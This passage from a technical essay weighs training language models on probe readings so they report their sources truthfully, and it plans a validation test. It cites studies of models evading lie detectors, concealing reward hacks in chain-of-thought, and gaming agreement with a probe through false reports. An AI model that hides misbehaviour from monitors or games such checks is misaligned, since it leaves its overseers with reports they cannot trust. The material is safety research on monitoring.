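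For preference training, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. Wehner and Fritz labeled the response with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. In a control, they chose the pairs using a classifier that reads only the text.

For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to predict toxic comments and added the probe's output to the loss:

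L = L_LM + λp(h).

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text. The probe stays fixed, and the gradient passes through it into the model's weights. The aim was to let a model learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic.

After training, Wehner and Fritz measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, held-out probes, and new probes trained on the finished model.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
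|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preference pairs (23% toxic before training)** | | | | |
| Chosen by text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| **Supervised fine-tuning (22% toxic before training)** | | | | |
| No probe in the loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
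| Ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training on the probe's choices reduced toxicity and left the probes accurate. Adding the probe to the supervised loss achieved very little. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses. Increasing the probe's weight, λ, didn't help. In a separate comparison of ways to combine ten probes, toxicity averaged 37% at both λ = 1 and λ = 1,000.

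Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training preserves detection because the model has to keep the features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. This explanation is doubtful, because the training data consists only of pairs of texts, whether a probe or a text classifier chose them. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy, so the low scores after training with the text classifier could be partly due to chance.

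The probe also scored the original model's responses before training began, so in this respect the method resembles a reward computed from a frozen copy. The method gives no more evidence than *Features as Rewards* about a reward computed from the model's internals as they change during training.

The two methods differ in more than the path of the gradient. In supervised fine-tuning, the text was fixed and toxic, and L_LM rewarded the model for predicting it. The model couldn't lower the probe's score by writing something milder, so the penalty could act only on its hidden states. We would expect the poor result from the gradient formula, but a fairer comparison would apply both methods to responses the model could change.

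### A signal can move without losing its ranking

The probes' AUROC stayed high during supervised fine-tuning even though the loss pushed their scores down. Wehner and Fritz think the scores fell for toxic and non-toxic text alike, which would leave the ranking intact. Lowering the threshold would then restore most of the accuracy.

This kind of shift could be serious for a provenance reward, because agreement between the probe and the model's report depends on the threshold. Suppose a probe gives every answer from memory a probability of 0.9 and every answer from a document a probability of 0.1. Training then lowers w·h + b by 3 for all answers. The probabilities become 0.31 and 0.005, and the AUROC is still 1. But with the threshold at 0.5, the probe now classifies every answer as coming from the document, so a model that always reports "the document" would agree with it every time.

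A developer who checked only the AUROC would see a perfect signal and perfect agreement, even though every report about an answer from memory was false. Recalibrating the threshold against labels of the true source would reveal the shift.

### Conditions that favoured honesty

Whether training with a detector makes a model more honest depends heavily on how the developer sets it up. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this with 65,000 examples, each containing some facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained a detector on hidden states using 5% of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. The test was severe because the labels favoured deceptive answers unless the detector caught them.

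They found that three conditions favoured honesty:

- The detector caught more than 90% of deceptive answers.
- The model learned from existing pairs of answers, as in DPO, instead of from answers it sampled during training.
- A strong penalty kept the model close to an honest starting model.

Reinforcement learning with a detector that caught 95% of deceptive answers produced a model that deceived in 8% of its responses. DPO with a detector that caught 82% produced a model that deceived in 15%. Cundy and Gleave also recommend a separate monitor that is not used for labelling.

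Other researchers have found that a model can learn to satisfy a monitor while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect.

For source reports, the condition of learning from existing pairs would be easy to meet, since a developer can write both possible reports for the same answer and use the signal to choose the preferred one. The required accuracy is harder to reach. The AttriWiki probes exceeded 90% on ordinary SQuAD answers but scored well below that when unrelated passages contained the words of the answer.

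The penalty may even work against the goal. In reinforcement learning, it changes the objective to

J = E[r] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_0),

where KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π_0, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This protected honesty because π_0 was already honest. If a model's source reports start out as misleading as Qwen2.5-7B's citations, a strong penalty would help preserve them. The penalty also applies only to output probabilities, so it doesn't prevent changes in hidden states that leave those probabilities alone.

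### Pressure on written reasoning

Developers have more experience with rewards that affect a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, than with rewards based on its internals. Monitors check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, much as readers rely on a model's report of its sources, and training can make the reasoning less informative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the reasoning. Reward hacking means satisfying the grader without doing the task as intended. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common during training, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't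 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. The model's reasoning would have looked cleaner by word count, even though the model hid about four times as many hacks.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate throughout training, which supports Google's explanation.

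Under this penalty, the model scored better by staying silent, whether or not it had taken a shortcut. An agreement reward also penalises the model for failing to report a source that the signal has detected. That protection fails whenever the signal misses an answer from memory, because the model then earns the reward by reporting "the document", just as it did by staying silent in Google's run.

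Accidental grading of reasoning doesn't always do so much damage. OpenAI investigated a similar accident in its own training and concluded that it probably hadn't substantially affected how well monitors could read the models' reasoning. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer finds the evidence largely reassuring and estimates that it removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

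Written reasoning can also become less useful for monitoring without any direct pressure on it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied two properties that make a model harder to monitor: how much it can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. They found that models can do more without written reasoning when the base model predicts text better and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase control over the reasoning. They consider both measures imperfect but expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also collects evidence that models that predict text better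 tend to be able to do more without written reasoning.

These trends make readings of the internals more attractive, because developers can learn less from the text. They also leave developers with less text to check those readings against. A short factual answer such as "Paris" may involve no written reasoning, so nothing in the text would contradict a false report about its source.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

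Training can also make written reasoning more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did this without using a monitor's verdict as the reward. They trained models to increase the mutual information between the reasoning C and the output Y,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

which is high when the output varies and the reasoning helps to predict it. On three models whose reasoning other training had made less informative, this recovered most or all of what monitors had lost. On models without that damage, it also improved predictions of unsafe behaviour, both by monitors that read the reasoning and by probes on the hidden states.

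The same objective would not work if a source report replaced the reasoning. In the France case, the model answers "Paris" whichever source it uses, so H(Y) = 0 and no report can add information about the answer. A version for source reports would have to use information about the source, which again requires a label or a signal.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three training methods on models whose inputs the researchers had altered. One method was reinforcement learning with a reward from a monitor, and the other two trained models on their own responses. Measured monitorability generally improved under all three, though the gain varied with the method, the model and the monitor. On some tasks, the paper's two scores led to different conclusions about whether monitoring had improved. A rise in one score alone is therefore weak evidence of better monitoring, even when the label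 comes from an experiment.

### Applying a frozen copy to source reports

The frozen copy worked well against hallucinations partly because whether a historical claim is false doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Provenance does.

Suppose the original model reads "Paris" in the document, and training later leads the model to answer from memory instead. The frozen copy receives the same document, question and answer, so it computes the same hidden states and the signal still indicates the document. The signal is S = s(x, y; θ₀), which depends on the original weights θ₀ but not on the current weights θ. Two models that write the same text therefore get the same reward, even if they use different sources.

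When the reading is taken from a frozen copy of the model, the trained model can't alter it by shifting its own hidden states, but the reading can still become wrong if the trained model's use of sources changes.

A developer could reduce this problem by having the frozen copy also write the answers, and training the model only to report on them. The reading would then come from the computation that produced the answer. But, as with any frozen target, the reports would describe the copy's sources, which may differ from the trained model's.

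Write Z₀ for the source the copy used and Z for the source the trained model would use on the same question. The earlier bound on false reports gains a third term:

P(R ≠ Z) ≤ P(R ≠ S) + P(S ≠ Z₀) + P(Z₀ ≠ Z).

Suppose the report disagrees with the signal in 3% of cases, the signal is wrong about the copy in 5%, and the two models use different sources in 4%. Under the bound, these errors could add up to 12% of reports being false. For Qwen2.5-7B, always reporting "the document" would be wrong only 8.2% of the time, so the trained reports could be no better than that constant answer even though each error rate is small.

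Replacing the copy with the current model before each round of training would keep the last term small. But each new copy includes any shift in the hidden states since the previous round, so the developer would also have to recalibrate or retrain the probe. Wehner and Fritz could do this with little work for toxicity because a text classifier supplied new labels. For provenance, the developer would need either new intervention labels or a new version of AttriWiki. The new AttriWiki would take less work but wouldn't cover cases where memory and document agree.

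## Whether to train on internal signals, and how to check the result

Some people think developers should never train on internal signals, even with repairs such as retraining probes and replacing frozen copies. Their objection concerns AI safety in general, where reading a model's internals may be the only way to discover that it is deceiving its developers. Models' reports about their sources are an easier case, because developers can also check them by changing the input.

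### The case for a ban

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), states the objection as a rule. If a model produces an output X by a method M, and people study M with a technique T, developers may train on X but never on M or T. They need T to detect misbehavior, and training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

In the France case, X is the answer and the source report, M is the computation that produced "Paris", and T is the probe. Rewarding the model for reports that match the probe's reading means training on T. If the rule is right, the probe's reading will stop tracking the true source, and the developer will not be able to tell that this has happened.

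Mowshowitz also warns about indirect pressure. A developer might use the probe only to find and repair faulty training questions, without ever rewarding its readings. The repairs would remove the faults the probe detects and leave the ones it misses, so many rounds of repair could still favour models that the probe misreads.

He expects the effects to come in two stages. Under light pressure, a model avoids detection by no longer misbehaving, because that solution is easier to find. Under much more pressure, it learns to misbehave without being detected. A short training run might therefore help, but the monitor's readings improve in both stages, so the developer can't use them to tell when to stop.

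*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training only on outputs can make written reasoning less informative, even when the monitor never sees the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. Each token also depends on earlier ones, so if safe-looking reasoning makes a safe output more likely, training reinforces both. A reward for citations alone might affect hidden states in a similar way, so a developer who trains only on outputs would still have to check that the probe works after training.

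The case for banning training on an internal signal is strongest when that signal is the only check available. Intervention labels don't depend on the model's internals, so they can still be used to check source reports after training has made the probe unreliable. The developer would lose a check that is easy to run, but could use the labels to detect the loss.

### The case for experiments

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the ban. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) argues that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Developers routinely reward answers that look good, even though this can teach a model to write answers that only look good. He sees no basic reason to allow imperfect proxies based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals, and he wants experiments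 to determine which proxies fail.

He also thinks we can use a model's internals to specify some goals that are hard to specify by behaviour, such as acting for the right reasons. Reporting provenance accurately is a good example of such a goal.

His argument about alternatives is the most relevant to source reports. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, usually finds the easiest way to improve the score. The probe has to be very robust if the model can do well only by breaking it, but if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to break than the intended behaviour is to learn.

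Truthful source reports should be easy to learn, but only if the model still has a record of its source when it reports. Writing "my own knowledge" instead of "the document" changes a few tokens but not the answer, so it doesn't reduce a reward for correct answers.

Other rewards can also discourage truthful reports. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026) discusses a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues that classifies a reward on a model's written reasoning as aligned with the reward on its output, unrelated to it, or in conflict with it. They found that conflicting rewards made the reasoning harder to monitor. By analogy, a reward for correct answers is unrelated to truthful source reports, but a reward model that prefers answers taken from documents conflicts with them. A developer would want to remove that conflict before adding a provenance reward.

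*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a comment by Bronson Schoen on Nanda's post. Schoen thinks the comparison with behaviour leaves out the need for a held-out detector, one that plays no part in training. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning and then the internals, but those who train on the internals have nothing deeper to check, so a clean reading may only mean that the problem is now hidden. Schoen also expects companies to use a profitable technique until someone shows that it hides problems, which he considers the wrong burden of proof.

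Nanda replies that model internals include many things. If linear probes stop working, developers may still be able to use non-linear probes or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Developers can also hold back probes that read different layers or were trained on different data.

He adds that these tools may not be reliable enough to be worth protecting, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector. This is a weak defence of training on provenance probes, because a probe too unreliable to check a model is also too unreliable to train it. Breaking one might still lose little, since nobody has tested one on answers that both the model's memory and the document support.

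For source reports, Schoen's sequence also has a further step after the internals, which is to edit the document.

### What the reward can change

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, accepts that Mowshowitz's argument applies to ordinary language models but thinks it doesn't apply to some other learning systems. His example in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so part of the brain's reward depends on a reading of their beliefs. But that reward mainly changes what people want, while a separate process updates what they believe, so the reward doesn't directly push beliefs into a form that the reading would miss.

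A language model lacks this separation, because training can adjust any of its weights to raise the reward. About a week after publishing, Byrnes added that separation doesn't fully remove the danger. If the system happens to try a deceptive plan that the reading doesn't detect, the reward will make that plan more common, even though it didn't directly create it.

williawa (2026), in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"*, favours using internals in training but likewise expects that simply adding a probe's score to the loss will fail. Reward hacking probably involves circuits throughout the model, while the probe reads a single direction, so training can rotate that direction much more easily than it can rebuild the circuits. A provenance probe that reads one direction has the same weakness.

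A model writes its source report after it has answered, so a developer could train the report separately from the answer, which most behaviour doesn't allow. The developer could add a small set of trainable weights and switch them on only for the report. The model would still use only its original weights to read the document, write the answer and fill the cache, so training couldn't change which source it used or the hidden states that the probe reads at the answer.

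This would also avoid a drawback of Li and colleagues' frozen target, because the model would answer users with the same weights its reports describe. Reports could still follow surface cues or repeat the probe's errors. Inline citations wouldn't improve, because the model writes them while answering. We don't yet know whether a small set of added weights could learn to read the source from the cache.

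If training changes all the weights, a developer has to decide whether to retrain the probe during the run. Nanda worries more about retraining the probe every 100 steps than about leaving it fixed. A fixed probe puts pressure on one direction, so a new probe will probably work afterwards. Repeated retraining puts pressure on every direction a probe could use, which may produce a model that no simple probe can read. A commenter objected that if one new probe has worked, the next probably will too. Nanda answered that each round of retraining adds to the pressure on the model to become unreadable.

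Keeping the probe fixed conflicts with the need for current readings, because the probe becomes less accurate as the hidden states drift. One compromise is to keep training runs short, leave the probe fixed throughout, and fit a new probe only to check the result.

### Keeping one measure out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, proposes a different rule, under which developers may train on any proxy if they keep a measure for validation and never train on that measure or anything similar to it.

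*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) uses a numerical example to argue for treating validation differently from training. In the example, 10% of a developer's training ideas would produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model trained against the test could easily learn to pass it.

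Suppose the developer trains 100 models, each with a different idea, and uses the test only to reject finished models that fail it. If 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, half of the models that pass are aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, the misaligned models probably learn to pass it, and only about 10% of the models that pass would be aligned.

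Rejecting models is expensive, because at a pass rate of 18% a developer would need between five and six runs on average to get a model that passes. The calculation also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. A commenter pointed out that the ideas may mostly succeed or mostly fail together, and MacDermott agreed that the method helps only when some but not all of them work.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on a test can also raise the share of models that are aligned. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

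o(A | T) = [P(T | A) / P(T | not A)] × o(A),

where A means that the model is aligned, T means that it passes the test, and o is the odds. In MacDermott's example, the test multiplies the odds by 9, from 1/9 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. Suppose that training on the test made it useless, so that the multiplier fell to 1, but raised the share of aligned models to 60%. The odds would then be 1.5. The developer would have done better by training on the test than by saving it for the end.

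If a second test were as good as the first, and training had not affected it, passing it would multiply the odds of 1.5 by 9, giving odds of 13.5, or a probability of 93%. For source reports, the developer could train on the probe and keep the intervention labels as the second test.

The gain depends on the second test staying accurate after training. *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against* found that training against one kind of monitor sometimes made another kind less accurate. Developers can also train against a held-out measure by accident, as Redwood Research warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

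Intervention labels could degrade if training makes a model more willing to accept an implausible date from a document. More of its answers would then follow the edited passages, so the labels would show an increase in document use that hadn't happened with the original passages. Comparing small and large edits would help reveal this. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B kept its remembered date more often when the edit was larger. If that difference shrinks after training, the model may have become more willing to accept implausible dates.

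As a stricter safeguard, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* (2025) proposes that developers run their safety evaluations on the version saved before any training on internals, and trust the trained version no more than the saved one. This could protect checks for deception, which might have to rely on reading the internals. It can't validate the new source reports, because the saved version doesn't produce them.

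### An acceptance test for source reports

A developer who trains source reports on a probe could use the following test to decide whether to accept the result:

1. Choose the test questions before training and keep them out of it. Include many that the model can answer unaided and whose documents agree with its memory. For each answer, record the true source according to an intervention, the signal, the model's report, and whether the answer is right.
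2. Take all four measurements again on the trained model, with new intervention labels.
3. Fit a new probe to the trained model's hidden states, using intervention labels from other questions, and compare it with the original probe.
4. Have a frozen copy of the original model process the trained model's answers, and take the original probe's reading from the copy.
5. Test kinds of source that were absent from training. If training used retrieved passages, the new sources could be a table, an earlier message from the user or the output of a calculator.
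6. Use interventions that played no part in training or in fitting the probe. If the earlier ones changed dates, the new ones could change names, remove every copy of a fact, or tell the model which source to prefer.

The last two steps help catch reports that follow a surface cue. Such reports could do well on questions like those used in training. Cheah and colleagues saw Llama's gains shrink on new tasks.

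A control model would show how much of any change comes from training in general. The developer could train it on the same questions and answers but shuffle the signal's readings among them, so that the reward carried no information about the source. Several runs with the real readings and several with the shuffled ones would be better than one of each, since Mendi and Bent found large differences between runs with the same reward.

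### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests 200 answers. Before training, the model draws half of them from documents and half from memory. The internal signal correctly identifies the source of 170 answers, and the model's own report does so for 120. The report is wrong mainly because the model usually names the document, whichever source it used.

After training, the signal and the report agree on 196 answers. At least three changes could produce this result. The reports may have become more truthful (transparency), the signal may have stopped tracking the source (decoupling), or the model may use documents more often than before (changed source use).

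| | Before training | Transparency | Decoupling | Changed source use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from documents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Answers from memory | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Signal and report agree | 114 | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| Signal is right | 170 | 172 | 125 | 185 |
| Report is right | 120 | 170 | 123 | 183 |
| Report is right, answers from documents | 95 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 151 of 160 |
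| Report is right, answers from memory | 25 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 26 of 100 | 32 of 40 |

A developer who looked only at agreement would see the same improvement, from 114 to 196, in all three cases. With two possible sources, exactly one of the signal and the report is right whenever they disagree, so with four disagreements their scores can differ by at most four. High agreement keeps the report's score close to the signal's, but it doesn't limit how often both are wrong.

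Relying on the signal's accuracy before training would be just as misleading. The signal was wrong about 15% of answers then. If the developer assumed the same error rate after training, the earlier bound would put the share of false reports at no more than 2% + 15% = 17%. In the decoupling case, 38.5% of the reports are actually false. The model still names the document as the source of most answers that came from memory, and the probe now misclassifies those answers in the same way.

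Changed source use gives the highest score for reports, but partly because more answers now come from the document. A model that always reported "the document" would be right 160 times, up from 100. Averaging the accuracy for the two sources corrects for this. By that measure, reports are about as accurate under changed source use (87%) as under transparency (85%), and less accurate under decoupling (62%).

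Whether the developer should accept the change in sources depends on how it affects the accuracy of the answers. Suppose the model switched from memory to documents for 60 answers, and in 10 of them the memory was right and the document was wrong. If the other answers were as accurate as before, accuracy would fall by five percentage points, an effect that a developer who only wanted better reports would not have intended.

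### What the new probe and the frozen copy add

The extra readings help to explain why the signal and the report now agree. Suppose that the wording of the answers hasn't changed, and that the developer gets these results, again invented:

| Reading | Transparency | Decoupling | Changed source use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe on the trained model | 172 right | 125 right | 185 right |
| New probe on the trained model | 174 right | 168 right | 186 right |
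| Original probe on the frozen copy | 170 right | 170 right | 128 right |

In the decoupling case, the new probe does much better than the original. The hidden states still contain information about the source, but no longer in the direction the original probe reads. The developer could replace the original probe, but the model's reports would still be false. If the new probe also did badly, training might have removed the information or put it into a form that this kind of probe can't read.

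The frozen copy does badly when the model's use of sources changes, because it still reflects the original model's sources. It is right about 119 (85%) of the 140 answers whose source stayed the same. Of the 60 answers whose source changed from memory to documents, it still indicates memory for 51 and is right about only 9. In total, it is right about 128 of the 200 answers.

The original probe therefore gives different readings on the trained model and the frozen copy if either the signal has decoupled or the model has changed its sources. The frozen copy's reading is more often right in the first case, and the trained model's reading is more often right in the second. The developer can't tell which has happened from the two readings alone and needs new intervention labels to find out.

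### Errors that reports inherit

Even successful training passes the signal's errors on to the reports. In this example, the signal was right for 170 answers and wrong for 30. Before training, the reports were wrong for 68 of the 170 and right for 18 of the 30. If the signal stayed the same and every report matched it, training would correct those 68 reports but make the other 18 wrong. The number of correct reports would rise from 120 to 170, the limit set by the signal's own accuracy.

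In the transparency case, 30 reports are wrong after training, and the signal is wrong about 27 of the same answers. Before training, the reports and the signal made different mistakes, so comparing them could reveal some of those mistakes. Now the reports mostly repeat the signal, so their agreement gives the developer little extra reason to believe either.

The inherited errors occur mainly in answers from documents. The original model was correct about the source of 95 out of 100 such answers, partly because it nearly always named the document. After training, it was correct for 86, because the probe mistakes some answers from documents for answers from memory.

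This matters more in ordinary use, where answers from memory are rarer than in the test. Suppose 82 of every 1,000 answers come from memory, the rate measured for Qwen2.5-7B. With the accuracies in the transparency case, training would reduce correct reports from about 893 to 858. The trained model would identify 69 of the 82 answers from memory, up from about 20, but it would also wrongly report "my own knowledge" for 129 answers from documents, up from 46.

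Training would therefore identify about 48 more answers from memory but also produce about 83 more false reports of memory. That is worthwhile only if missing an answer from memory is more than about 1.7 times as bad as wrongly reporting one. So a developer should check the reports on a natural mixture of answers as well as on a balanced set.

### How much the test can detect

Two hundred answers are enough to distinguish the transparency and decoupling cases. The 95% interval for accuracy is about 80% to 90% with 170 correct reports, and about 55% to 68% with 123. After a change in source use, only 40 answers from memory remain, so the interval for reports about those answers is much wider, about 68% to 92%. The developer would need to find more such answers.

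Errors in the intervention labels make the transparency and decoupling cases harder to tell apart. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, the measured difference between the two cases shrinks from 23.5 percentage points to 18.8. That is still easy to see, but a smaller improvement could be missed.

Label errors can also make a model's use of sources appear to change when it hasn't. If only 8.2% of answers come from memory and the labels are right for 95% of answers from each source, about 37 of every 100 answers labelled "memory" are mislabelled. Suppose the developer takes 100 answers with each label and tests the same untrained model again, using a different edit that is equally accurate but makes unrelated errors. About 62 of the "memory" answers and 95 of the "document" answers would keep their labels. The number labelled "document" would rise from 100 to about 133 without any training.

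To avoid this, the developer can collect two sets of labels from the untrained model, using one to choose the questions and the other as the baseline. The trained model's labels should come from the same kind of edit as the baseline labels.

If a trained model fails the test, the developer will probably change the training and try again. After enough attempts, one model may pass by luck or because of a weakness in the test. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to a validation measure in this way, though he thinks the risk is much smaller than when they train on it directly. A developer could reserve a second set of questions and interventions and use it only once, on the model that finally passes.
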